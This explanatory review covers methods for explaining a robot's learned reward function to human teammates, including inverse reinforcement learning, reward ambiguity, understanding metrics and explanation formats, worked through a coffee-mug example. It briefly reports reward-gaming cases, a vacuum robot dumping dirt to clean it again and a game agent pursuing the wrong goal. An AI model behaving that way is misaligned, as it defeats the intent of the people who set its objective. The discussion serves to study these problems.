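# Explaining a Robot's Reward Function to Its Human Teammates: Methods and Evidence

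## What a reward function is and why a teammate would need it explained

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. A robot or software agent with a reward function tries to get the highest total it can over time, and much of robotics and AI describes an agent's goal this way. An engineer can write the rule by hand, but for many everyday tasks nobody can write down everything people care about, so researchers also build robots that infer the rule from what people demonstrate, choose or correct. Either way, the rule can be wrong, and a person working beside the robot usually can't see the rule. A reward explanation is any information that tells that person what the robot is trying to maximise, such as a list of its priorities or a few clips of it at work. Researchers draw on explainable AI, human-robot interaction and AI alignment to study whether such explanations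 help people understand the robot better, and whether people can then catch and repair a wrong goal.

### States, policies and a mug of coffee

The usual mathematical setting for a reward function is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition. An MDP has a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. It also has starting probabilities, a rule for how likely each next state is after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of states and actions called a trajectory. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along the trajectory,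 and an optimal policy has the highest expected return.

None of this fixes what the reward function looks like inside. Work on robot arms mostly uses a linear one:

R(s) = w·φ(s)

Here φ(s) is a list of features, which are measurable aspects of the state s, and w is a list of weights that set how much each feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. The robot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled an expert demonstrator as maximising a reward of this form over known features. For a short route without discounting, the total score is w·φ(route), where φ(route) is the sum of the features along the route.

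*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee down to a table while a person sits nearby. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds a laptop to the workspace. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the reward depends on four features: how far the mug tilts, how close it comes to the laptop, how close it comes to the person, and the length of the path. The person dislikes all four, so the true weights are negative: (−4, −3, −5, −1). The robot has learned (−4, 0, −5, −1), so three of its weights are exactly right, but it gives no weight to how close the mug comes to the laptop.

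| Route | Tilt | Laptop | Person | Path length | True score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, over the laptop | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −10 | −4 |
| B, the long way round | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 | −6 |
| C, past the person | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | −14 | −14 |

Route A's true score, for instance, is (−3 × 2) + (−1 × 4) = −10. The person wants B, but the robot scores A highest of the three, so it takes A and carries hot coffee over the laptop. Its scores for B and C are correct, and nobody would notice a problem on a day with no laptop on the table.

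### Why demonstrations don't settle the reward

A weight of 0 for the laptop can easily come out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which the robot watches behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. To reason backwards like this the robot needs a model of how people act on what they want. Early IRL work assumed that demonstrators act optimally. People don't, and researchers soon moved to the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model, in which a person usually picks a good option and sometimes a worse one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the general form. For a linear reward and a demonstrated route ξ it becomes

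P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(ξ′))

where the sum runs over every route ξ′ that the person could have shown. The number β stands for how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person always picks the best route, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains. The robot then applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies its prior probability for each candidate w by the probability which that w gives to the demonstration, and rescales.

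Suppose the robot is considering only two candidates, the true weights and the learned ones, and the person can show only A, B or C and shows B. With β = 1, the true weights give that choice a probability of 0.98 and the learned weights give it 0.12, so a single demonstration shifts the odds about 8 to 1 towards the truth. With β = 0.25, the robot expects more errors from the person. The probabilities are then 0.67 and 0.36, so the odds shift by less than 2 to 1 and the robot learns little from each demonstration.

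If there is no laptop on the table, every route has a laptop value of 0. The two sets of weights then agree on every route's score, and the odds don't change however many demonstrations the person provides. This problem, where many reward functions fit the same data, is called reward ambiguity. Ng and Russell treated it as a key issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), under the name "degeneracy". Collecting more data of the same kind may not help, because two rewards that produce identical expert behaviour stay indistinguishable even with infinitely many demonstrations, as Skalse and colleagues point out.

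A teacher can also mislead the robot with the laptop in plain view. Merker and colleagues start from the observation that people have limited working memory and can't attend to every feature at once. Someone concentrating on keeping the mug upright may let it drift over the keyboard, and a robot that assumes one β for all features will read the drift as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter. (Robots can look for such neglected features and ask for corrective demonstrations, as in Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*.)

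Some ambiguity is harmless. With the other three weights right, any laptop weight below −1 makes the robot prefer B to A, so a robot that learned −1.5 instead of −3 would still choose B. But if somebody moves a chair and route B grows from 6 to 8, the person still prefers B, at −8 against −10 for A, while the robot that learned −1.5 scores A at −7 and goes over the laptop. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that most of the data sources they study are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the learning took place, but that the guarantees can fail when the environment changes. Their strongest theorem on this requires rewards that depend on the next state as well as the current one. The mug's reward doesn't, so this example shows only a mild form of the problem.

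Their catalogue also includes potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. The individual rewards may then look nothing like the old ones, but the optimal policy and the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator stay the same. Doubling all the weights and halving β likewise leaves the formula above unchanged. So a person who compares a robot's numbers with their own may see a disagreement where there is none.

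Researchers disagree about how well the Boltzmann model describes people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple model can capture how preferences turn into behaviour. Most IRL methods assume, for example, that people are neutral about risk and discount the future exponentially, but plenty of behavioural evidence contradicts both assumptions. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, argue that if a model can't explain what people do when the reward is known, it can't recover the correct reward from what they do. However, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that a Boltzmann model with a fitted β can approximate many systematic biases, and that the serious mistake is to set β too high and read every slip as a preference. *Mitigating Cognitive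 Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs, still describes the Boltzmann model as standard and says researchers usually fix β in advance.

### Teaching a robot whose beliefs nobody can see

McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 articles and found that definitions of "value alignment" were diverse and often shallow. Researchers who study reward explanations use the term narrowly, to mean bringing the robot's reward function into agreement with the human's. McKinlay and colleagues think this usage probably stems from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). That paper describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot has a belief,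 meaning a probability for each possible reward function, and updates it by watching the human act.

Doing a task well is not always the best way for a human to teach it to a robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a small example about paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, but the robot doesn't know θ. Suppose θ = 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot concludes that staples are what matters and makes 90 more, for a joint total of 46.92. The human does better to make one of each, which gives up 0.02 but leaves the robot with a better belief about θ. The robot then makes 50 of each, and the total is 51.

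The same researchers tested the idea on a grid-navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards. In an expert demonstration, the demonstrator goes to the best spot and stays there. In an instructive one, the demonstrator also visits other good spots. The robot learned the reward better from instructive demonstrations on every measure the researchers used. No people took part, and a program chose the demonstrations using an exact model of how the robot would interpret them.

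*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a more realistic human, who chooses noisily, by the Boltzmann rule, but takes the robot's current belief into account. The robot in turn assumes that the human does this. In the paper's kitchen example, the human wants soup but the robot believes the plan is salad, so the human waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects to be taught infers that anyone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup, while a robot running standard IRL does not pick up on this. With four recipes and β = 5, the success rate was 97%, against 46% under standard IRL. With a very erratic human (β = 1), both did badly, at 29% and 24%. These figures, too, were calculated from the model, not measured in experiments with people.

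All of this depends on the human knowing what the robot believes. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a person can't observe the belief directly, and they assume that the person can compute it or infer it from the robot's behaviour. That's plausible for soup and salad but much less so for the mug, because a robot with a laptop weight of 0 and one with a weight of −3 move identically until a laptop appears. There is also no signal that the robot has finished learning. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) criticises cooperative IRL and related methods on this point, because they aim for the robot to converge eventually on the human's values but provide no way to check whether it has.

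### Having the robot report its estimate

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes that the robot report its current estimate of the reward while it is still learning, so that the human can see where the gaps are and focus their teaching there. Sanneman's MIT doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), develops this into a general scheme of the same name, in which the robot infers the human's reward from teaching and the human infers the robot's estimate from explanations. The mug's owner would learn that the robot gives laptops no weight before it carried coffee over one, and could demonstrate keeping the mug away from them.

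Sanneman and Shah divide explanations by the kind of information they contain. A feature-space explanation lists features and their weights: tilt −4, laptop 0, person −5, path length −1. A policy-space explanation shows or describes behaviour that results from the reward, for example with a clip of the arm taking route A.

The list of weights shows the error in one line, provided the reader knows what the numbers mean and thinks about laptops at all. To work out what the robot will do, though, the reader has to carry out the multiplication in the table, or something like it, for routes they may never have considered. The clip shows what the robot will do but not why. Someone who sees the robot pick A over B, and knows that path length has a weight of −1, can work out only that the laptop's weight is above −1. It might be 0, −0.9, or even positive. The viewer is doing inverse reinforcement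 learning on the robot and faces the same ambiguity the robot did. A clip of the robot choosing B over C would show nothing about the laptop.

### Written reward, learned reward, pursued goal

So far, "the robot's reward" has meant the weights the robot learned. An explanation may instead describe a reward that somebody wrote, or the goal that the agent's behaviour actually serves, and these can differ.

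A reward can be wrong even when a programmer wrote it and the robot did not have to learn it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so its optimal policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Explaining this reward to one of the programmer's colleagues might well expose the flaw. In the mug example, nobody wrote the weights, so the only thing to report is the robot's own estimate of them.

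The pursued goal causes a subtler problem, and the standard demonstration uses a game-playing agent, not a robot. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran skilfully past the obstacles to the end of the level and ignored the coin. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses, the reward itself was correct, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the general phenomenon as one in which a model, in a new situation, still has the abilities needed for the intended goal but behaves consistently with some other goal.

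An accurate feature-space explanation of the coin agent's reward would therefore mislead people into thinking that only the coin matters to the agent. Clips of its behaviour would inform them better, but only if they included a level with the coin in an unusual place. This problem is less likely with the mug robot, which scores each route with its learned weights and takes the best one, so the weights describe the goal it pursues, apart from planning errors. A policy that a network has learned by trial and error may not pursue the goal its reward describes, and if the reward is itself a neural network, there may be no readable list of weights.

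### From the reward to the team's results

Suppose the mug robot displays its weights, including "laptop: 0". For the display to help, it has to match the weights the planner uses. The owner has to read it, form a roughly correct picture of what the robot is optimizing for, and notice that the 0 is a mistake, which means comparing the weights with preferences they may never have put into words. They then have to correct the robot in a way that changes only the laptop weight. Finally, the owner and robot have to do the job better together, even after counting the time and effort spent on reading and correcting.

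Any of these steps can fail after the earlier ones have succeeded. A person may recite the weights perfectly and see nothing wrong with them. Another may spot the error at once but tip the mug while pushing the arm away from the laptop, which teaches the robot that tilting is fine. Losey and colleagues found that this kind of unintended learning is a real problem with physical corrections. Simulations provide little evidence about the middle steps. A program standing in for the owner can read every weight without error and has access to the true reward, so it can test how well a robot learns from corrections, but not whether a person would have understood the display or noticed the 0.

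## Measuring whether a person has understood a robot's reward

A test of reward understanding compares the reward a robot actually uses with the reward a person thinks it uses. The quality of the reward is irrelevant, because a person can perfectly understand a bad one. Researchers set tasks they can score, because people's ratings of their own understanding, though easiest to collect, don't track accuracy.

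Suppose the owner of the mug robot glances at its display, sees sensible-looking negative numbers and assumes that the robot's weights for tilt, laptop, person and path length match their own, which are (−4, −3, −5, −1). The robot's laptop weight is actually 0, although the other three match. A good test should clearly reveal this mistake.

### Four tasks

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* proposes four tasks for testing how well people understand rewards that are linear in their features. In free response, people describe the reward in their own words. In feature sub-selection, they look at a list of candidate features and pick the ones the reward uses. In preference elicitation, they choose which of two behaviours the reward favours, and in best demonstration, they show the behaviour they think would score highest. The paper also combines the results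 into composite scores. It outlines an experiment but has no data from participants.

Researchers can mark each task in more than one way. Here is how the mistaken owner does under some very simple scoring rules, where R is the robot's reward, ξ* is the route it scores highest and ξ_H is the route the person chooses:

| Task | Simple scoring rule | Owner's result |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | features of the reward that the person names ÷ features in the reward | 3/3 = 1 |
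| Feature sub-selection | features in both the person's set and the robot's ÷ features in either | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Preference elicitation | pairs answered correctly ÷ pairs shown | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Best demonstration | R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H), where 0 is perfect | −4 − (−6) = 2 |

In free response, the owner writes that the robot keeps the mug upright, stays away from people and laptops, and takes short routes. This answer names all three features in the robot's reward, so it earns full marks even though it wrongly includes laptops. A marker could deduct something for that error. A worse problem is that a correct description of this robot needn't mention laptops, so an owner who has noticed that the robot ignores them and one who has never thought about them may well write identical descriptions.

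Feature sub-selection avoids this problem because the person has to decide whether "laptop" belongs in the set. But the list also reminds them of laptops, and they won't have such a list at home, so a good score may overstate what they would have noticed for themselves. The task also doesn't test whether they understand the weights. Someone who mistakenly thinks the robot's reward gives more weight to short paths than to not spilling coffee can still select all the right features.

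With preference elicitation, the result depends on which pairs the tester shows. The owner correctly expects the robot to prefer A to C and B to C, and wrongly expects it to prefer B to A. A tester who shows only B and C would record a perfect score, while one who already suspects a problem with laptops can expose it with a single question. (The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), likewise compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking a reward gives, but it is a tool for people who design rewards.)

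The last number in the table is hard to interpret because its scale is arbitrary. The owner's route scores 2 points lower than the route the robot would choose, but doubling all the robot's weights would increase the shortfall to 4 without changing the robot's behaviour.

### Feature ranking and normalised demonstrations

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use two measures that always fall between 0 and 1. For feature ranking, a person puts the features in order of importance. The researchers break this order into pairwise comparisons, such as "tilt matters more than path length", and do the same for the actual weights. The score is the overlap between the two sets:

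FR = (number of comparisons in both sets) / (number of comparisons in either set)

The robot's order by size of weight is person, tilt, path length, laptop. The owner's order is person, tilt, laptop, path length. Four features make six pairs, and the two orders agree on five of them. They disagree on path length and laptop, so that pair adds two different comparisons, one from each order, for a total of seven. The score is the share of these comparisons that appear in both orders, which is 5/7, or about 0.71. Random orders would score about 0.37 on average.

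Best demonstration now takes the worst possible behaviour, ξ⁻, into account:

BD = 1 − [R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)] / [R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻)]

The robot scores route A at −4, B at −6 and C at −14. When asked to show what the robot would do, the owner chooses B, which is 2 points below the best route. The best and worst routes are 10 points apart, so the owner gets 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Doubling the weights no longer changes the owner's score.

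So the owner has 0.71 and 0.8. Neither number would worry anybody.

This is largely because feature ranking treats every pair alike. Another owner might know that the robot ignores laptops but think it cares slightly more about tilt than about people, and so believe the weights are (−5, 0, −4, −1). This owner also has one pair in the wrong order and scores 0.71 on feature ranking, but correctly predicts route A and so gets a perfect 1 on best demonstration.

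A ranking by importance also loses the sign of each weight. Someone who thought the robot was drawn towards people, with a weight of +5 instead of −5, would score 1 on feature ranking but would choose route C, past the person, and score 0 on best demonstration. The ranking depends on units too. If an engineer measures path length in units ten times as long, its weight changes from −1 to −10 and path length moves from third place to first, although the robot has not changed.

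The best-demonstration measure avoids these problems but has others. If there's no laptop on the table, the mistaken owner chooses the same route as the robot and scores 1. Adding a sufficiently bad alternative also inflates scores. If the robot would score the added route at −30, the owner's 0.8 becomes 0.92. The measure also depends on how well people plan, since a person who knows all the weights may still fail to find the best route through a complicated workspace.

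The score of 0.8 also looks so mild because the formula measures the owner's mistake using the robot's reward, under which B is only a little worse than A. Sanneman and colleagues note that the same metrics can also measure how well a robot has learned what a human wants, in which case the human's reward is used for scoring. The owner values B at −6, A at −10 and C at −14, so the robot's choice of A scores 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. (Feature ranking gives 5/7 in both directions.) Calculating the scores under both rewards would help a researcher judge whether a misunderstanding is dangerous.

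### Do the metrics measure the same thing?

Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, tested metrics of this kind on people. According to Sanneman's thesis, the study covered four metrics that researchers can use even without direct access to the human's true reward. Sanneman and Shah then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of measures whose scores rise and fall together, and found two components. The first, feature alignment, is how similar the human's features and weights are to the agent's, and it includes the feature ranking metric. The second, policy alignment, is how similar the resulting behaviour is, and it includes the best demonstration metric.

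This fits the mug example, where one person scored 1 and 0 on the two measures and another scored 0.71 and 1. A study that reports only one measure can easily miss what the other would show. But four metrics aren't many to base two components on, and a factor analysis can only show how the scores vary together, not whether people with high scores on both would notice a wrong reward.

The 2024 experiments instead tested whether people score worse when the explanation is worse. They used tasks on a screen, with no robot. In one, participants saw a 5×5 grid whose squares had rewards between −1 and +1, and had to find the most rewarding path from a start square to a goal. The explanation was a heat map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions. Some maps followed the real rewards closely, while others followed something less relevant, such as each square's horizontal position. Sanneman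 and colleagues measured each map's quality by its distortion, which is the average squared error of the best possible prediction of the rewards from the map.

Fifty-one people took part, and the researchers dropped six for failed attention checks or incomplete answers. Everyone first saw example explanations with the correct responses, so confusion about the questions probably doesn't explain the results. Scores for feature ranking and best demonstration both fell as distortion rose. For feature ranking, the rank correlation with distortion was −0.83 when the rewards were random and −0.97 when they fell off smoothly from one square. For best demonstration, the correlations were −0.68 and −0.63, respectively.

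A model fitted to the data from both grids predicts that a map with no distortion would produce a best-demonstration score of 1.02, slightly above the maximum, but a feature-ranking score of only 0.35. That ranking score would be very poor on the mug task, yet here it is predicted alongside near-perfect paths. Feature-ranking scores are useful for comparing explanations of the same reward, but no absolute score serves as a general pass mark.

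In the other experiment, 47 people had to collect samples whose value depended on their colour. Feature ranking still tracked distortion, but best demonstration didn't. Sanneman and colleagues point to the explanations, which were visually more complex than those for the grid. The task itself wasn't too hard, because pilot participants had solved it optimally. It seems that people could read the order of the colours from a heat map but couldn't use it to plan a path.

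### Deciding what a person needs to know

The work described so far treats the whole reward as what a person must learn, but most people who work with a robot need only some of it. A technician who services the arm's joints doesn't need to know how its reward treats laptops. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (2022), an earlier proposal by Sanneman and Shah, takes its method from research on pilots and other operators of complex systems. Situation awareness, as the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1995, has three levels: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. SAFE-AI turns these into three levels of explanation. Level 1 covers what the system did or is doing. Level 2 covers why, including its goals and rewards, and level 3 covers what it will do next or would do in other circumstances.

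Designers use a goal-directed task analysis to find out what a particular user needs. They list the person's goals and sub-goals, the decisions each sub-goal requires, and the information at each level that those decisions depend on. They then test the user with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which an experimenter runs a simulation of the task, freezes it at random moments and asks questions drawn from the list. The framework's example is a planetary rover searching for water. During a drive between two sites, the engineer might have to say how much charge the battery has (level 1), how much power the drive to the next site requires (level 2), and whether the rover can get there and still do its science task (level 3).

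For the mug's owner, one relevant decision is whether to leave a laptop on the table while the robot serves coffee. The questions might be:

- Which route is the arm taking now?
- Does passing over a laptop lower its score?
- If you leave your laptop there, where will the mug go?

The mistaken owner gets the last two wrong. On feature ranking, the same belief affects only one pair in six. The difference comes from the choice of questions, because the task analysis started from a decision in which the laptop mattered.

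The questions also test separately whether a person knows the weights and whether they know what those weights lead to. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* warns that getting from level 2 to level 3 often takes calculations that people can't do by hand or in the time available, and recommends giving them the prediction when it does.

The evidence for SAGAT comes mostly from other settings. Endsley's reviews describe it as a sensitive and reliable measure that predicts people's performance. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, cited in the framework, people answered SAGAT-style questions about automated agents, and more transparent interfaces improved both comprehension and prediction. The rover example is only an illustration. Situation awareness is necessary but not sufficient for good teamwork, according to the framework.

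When the reward is wrong, the weak point is the task analysis. The list will include a question about laptops only if somebody thinks of them, and a team that forgot laptops when it built the robot can easily forget them again when it writes the test.

### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) evaluate an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision, instead of measuring understanding. The decision problem consists of an unknown state of the world, with a probability for each possible state, a set of actions, and a utility for each action in each state.

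This example returns to the mug, with more invented numbers. There is a laptop on the table, and the owner must either let the robot carry the coffee or carry it themselves. The laptop weight is −3 in 80% of robots of this model and 0 in the other 20%, which are faulty. A good robot takes route B, which the owner values at −6, while a faulty one takes route A, which the owner values at −10. Carrying the mug themselves is a bother that the owner values at −7, whichever kind of robot they have.

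| Who decides | Faulty robots caught | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows only the 80/20 odds | none | −6.8 |
| Owners without a display of the weights | half | −6.5 |
| Owners with the display | three quarters | −6.35 |
| An ideal decision-maker who knows the weights | all | −6.2 |

In the top row, letting the robot carry the mug gives 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × (−10) = −6.8, which is slightly better than the person always carrying it. The ideal decision-maker takes over only from faulty robots and gets 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × (−7) = −6.2. Guo and colleagues call the difference, 0.6, the theoretic value of explanation. It is the most that better information could add to a decision based on the odds alone.

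But even without a display, owners in this example notice half of the faulty robots, perhaps from the way the arm sets off, and never take over from a good one. An explanation can therefore add at most 0.3, which is the human-complementary value. The display actually adds 0.15, its behavioural value. To measure this behavioural value with real people, researchers would assign the display at random and compare the two groups' decisions.

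If there were never a laptop on the table, all three values would be zero because good and faulty robots would take the same routes. The weight would still be wrong, and a person could pass or fail a test on it, but no decision would depend on the answer. Guo and colleagues recommend checking whether any decision does before running a study.

They prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the model's inputs and prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from that same information. On this view, explanations help only because people don't extract everything from the information they have. A reward display, however, can give even an ideal reasoner new information, because the owner can't see the weights. The benchmark for a reward explanation therefore has to be someone who knows the weights, as in the bottom row of the table.

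Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse two experiments in which an AI helped people classify text, but they haven't applied it to reward explanations. In the first experiment, people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Heat maps that marked the important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and examples of similar reviews raised it by 8. In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions lacked, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

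In another condition of the hotel experiment, the heat map highlighted words at random. This raised accuracy by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Random highlighting can't convey anything about how the model works, so people can make better decisions after an explanation without understanding the system any better. To show that a reward explanation worked because people understood the reward, researchers will need to test understanding as well as decisions.

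Guo and colleagues also test something closer to detecting a wrong objective. A language model, standing in for people, judged whether a text classifier's training data included toxic comments, using features extracted from inside the classifier. Showing it more features improved its accuracy, by up to 4 percentage points with five features.

The method also requires a utility function. An experimenter can tell participants in a laboratory what to value, but at home the utility is the owner's reward function, which nobody has written down. When the utility is uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating an explanation's value over a class of possible utilities and taking the worst case. For the mug, that would mean checking whether the display still helps an owner who barely cares about the laptop, or one who would much rather not get up to fetch the coffee.

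## Stating the features and weights, and the effort this costs people

The simplest way to explain a linear reward is to list all of its features and weights. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* calls this direct statement and describes two shorter alternatives. A feature subset gives only some of the features. An abstraction merges related features into a broader concept and describes the reward using that concept. Shorter explanations are attractive because they take less effort to read, and someone with a simple request may not want to study a table of numbers. But both alternatives leave out information, which may include the part of the reward that is wrong.

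### Three displays of one faulty reward

The mug robot's laptop weight is 0 when it should be −3, and its other three weights are right. Here are three ways to display its reward:

| Explanation | What the owner reads | Route the owner expects |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | tilt −4, laptop 0, person −5, path length −1 | A, over the laptop |
| Subset: the three largest weights | person −5, tilt −4, path length −1 | A or B |
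| Abstraction: laptop and person merged | tilt −4, closeness to things −2.5, path length −1 | B, the long way round |

The robot actually takes A.

The error is easy to spot in a full list of four numbers, but real tables often hold other objects besides a laptop. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues simulate an arm that carries coffee across a table with an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker on it, none of which matters to the task. If the mug robot's list included these objects, it would have eight features, five of them with a weight of 0, and only the laptop's 0 would be wrong. The owner would have to consider each 0 separately, because "laptop: 0" would look no more suspicious than "fork: 0".

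The subset in the table keeps the features with the largest weights. Laptops are missing because the robot is indifferent to them. An owner who assumes that the robot ignores anything unlisted will correctly predict route A. One who assumes that laptops were too minor or too obvious to list will predict B and leave the laptop where it is. The same rule works well for the opposite mistake, a large weight on something that shouldn't matter. If the robot had learned a weight of −6 for apples, "apple −6" would be at the top of the list and would look odd to almost anyone.

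The abstraction is worse than the subset because it makes the owner confident in a wrong answer, whereas the subset only left them guessing about laptops. A designer who thinks of laptops and people as things to keep clear of might add the two closeness features together and give the total the average of their weights, −2.5. Routes A and C then both have a closeness of 2 and a path length of 4, so both score −9. B scores −6, so the owner expects the robot to take it. Comparing the display with their own preferences doesn't help the owner much. If their weights are merged in the same way, closeness to things gets a weight of −4, so the robot looks slightly bolder than they would like but still seems to prefer the same route.

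A selection rule that doesn't depend on the robot's own weights would do better. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues give a language model a description of the task and ask it which features a typical person would consider necessary to do the task safely and successfully. They use the answer to narrow what the robot might ask about, but a designer could use the same filter to choose which weights to display. It would probably drop the apple and the fork and keep the laptop, so the owner would see "laptop: 0" in a short list. This still requires somebody to have defined a laptop feature, because without one even the full list would omit the laptop.

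### How people cope with longer rewards

Sanneman and Shah compared a broad range of explanation types in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They gave participants explanations of rewards with different numbers of features, then tested how well the participants understood the rewards. They also measured workload, the mental effort a task demands relative to what a person has available. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

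People had a higher workload and understood the reward less well when it had more features. This is probably because the number of trade-offs grows much faster than the number of features. Going from four features to eight raises the number of pairs a person might want to weigh against each other from six to 28.

Direct statement remained effective however many features there were, so participants could evidently use longer lists, at least at the lengths tested. However, full or nearly full information was associated with higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than anything except direct statement. When the reward had many features, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

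*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* supports showing the whole reward to people who have time to read it. The case for abstractions depends on the reader being busy or the reward being long, and on the abstractions being good. The abstractions in this comparison were groupings that people had made by hand, as Sanneman and colleagues point out in their later work. A sensible person might make a grouping such as "things to keep clear of", and a test of overall understanding may barely detect the harm it does.

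More explanation doesn't always mean more effort. Sanneman and colleagues cite studies of AI systems in which added transparency lowered workload, because people had critical information at hand, and others in which it raised workload or made little difference. An owner with no display may have to watch the arm the whole time, which is tiring too.

### Busy people and bigger teams

Besides the number of features, the experiments in Sanneman's thesis vary task complexity and team complexity. Task complexity is the number of tasks a person has to do at once when the explanation arrives, and team complexity is the number of agents that share the work.

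Task complexity matters because people are usually doing something else when they read an explanation. The owner may be on a video call on the laptop the mug is moving towards, and any attention they give the display is taken from the call. Like the 2022 comparison, the thesis experiments together suggest that direct and complete information helps people understand the reward but adds to their workload. Abstractions were again a promising compromise, provided they suited the domain, the context and the user.

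A more surprising result is that people rated scenarios more positively when they had more agents. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated ones. Suppose one household robot serves coffee, clears plates and waters the plants, and its reward has 12 features. People would then have 66 pairs of features to weigh against each other. With three robots that do one job each and have four features apiece, there would be only 18 pairs in total. The difference shrinks if the robots have to keep out of each other's way, because each then needs extra features for the others. The ratings were also subjective, so they don't show that people knew what the larger teams were optimising.

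### The information bottleneck

If the quality of an abstraction matters so much, it would help to have a method for choosing one. Sanneman and colleagues use the information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999. The method sorts inputs into groups so that the groups are as simple as possible but still predict something of interest. Here X is the input (a route, say, or a square on a map), Y is its reward, and Z is the group that the method puts it in. The method looks for the grouping that maximises

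I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z)

Both terms are mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. I(Y;Z) is the informativeness of the grouping, or how much knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the reward. I(X;Z) is its complexity, or how much knowing the group reduces uncertainty about which input it is. Complexity is 0 if everything is in one group, 1 bit with two equally likely groups, and 3 bits with eight equally likely groups. For example, a language that distinguishes "crimson" from other reds has a more complex system of colour words than one that just has "red".

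The parameter β sets the penalty for complexity, so a higher β produces fewer, broader groups. It is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann model of human choice.

Bits measure whether two rewards differ, but not by how much, so by that measure mistaking −4 for −6 is as bad as mistaking −4 for −14. Sanneman and colleagues therefore judge the finished groupings by reward distortion, the same average squared error they used to rate their heat maps.

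As an example, suppose the three mug routes are equally likely. The faulty robot scores A at −4, B at −6 and C at −14. To simplify the informativeness calculation, let Y record only whether a route is acceptable to the robot (A and B) or bad (C). The distortion column uses the full scores.

| Grouping | Complexity, bits | Informativeness, bits | Objective at β = 0.5 | Reward distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
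| All three together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.7 |
| A with C; B alone | 0.92 | 0.25 | −0.21 | 16.7 |
| A with B; C alone | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.7 |
| Each route alone | 1.58 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0 |

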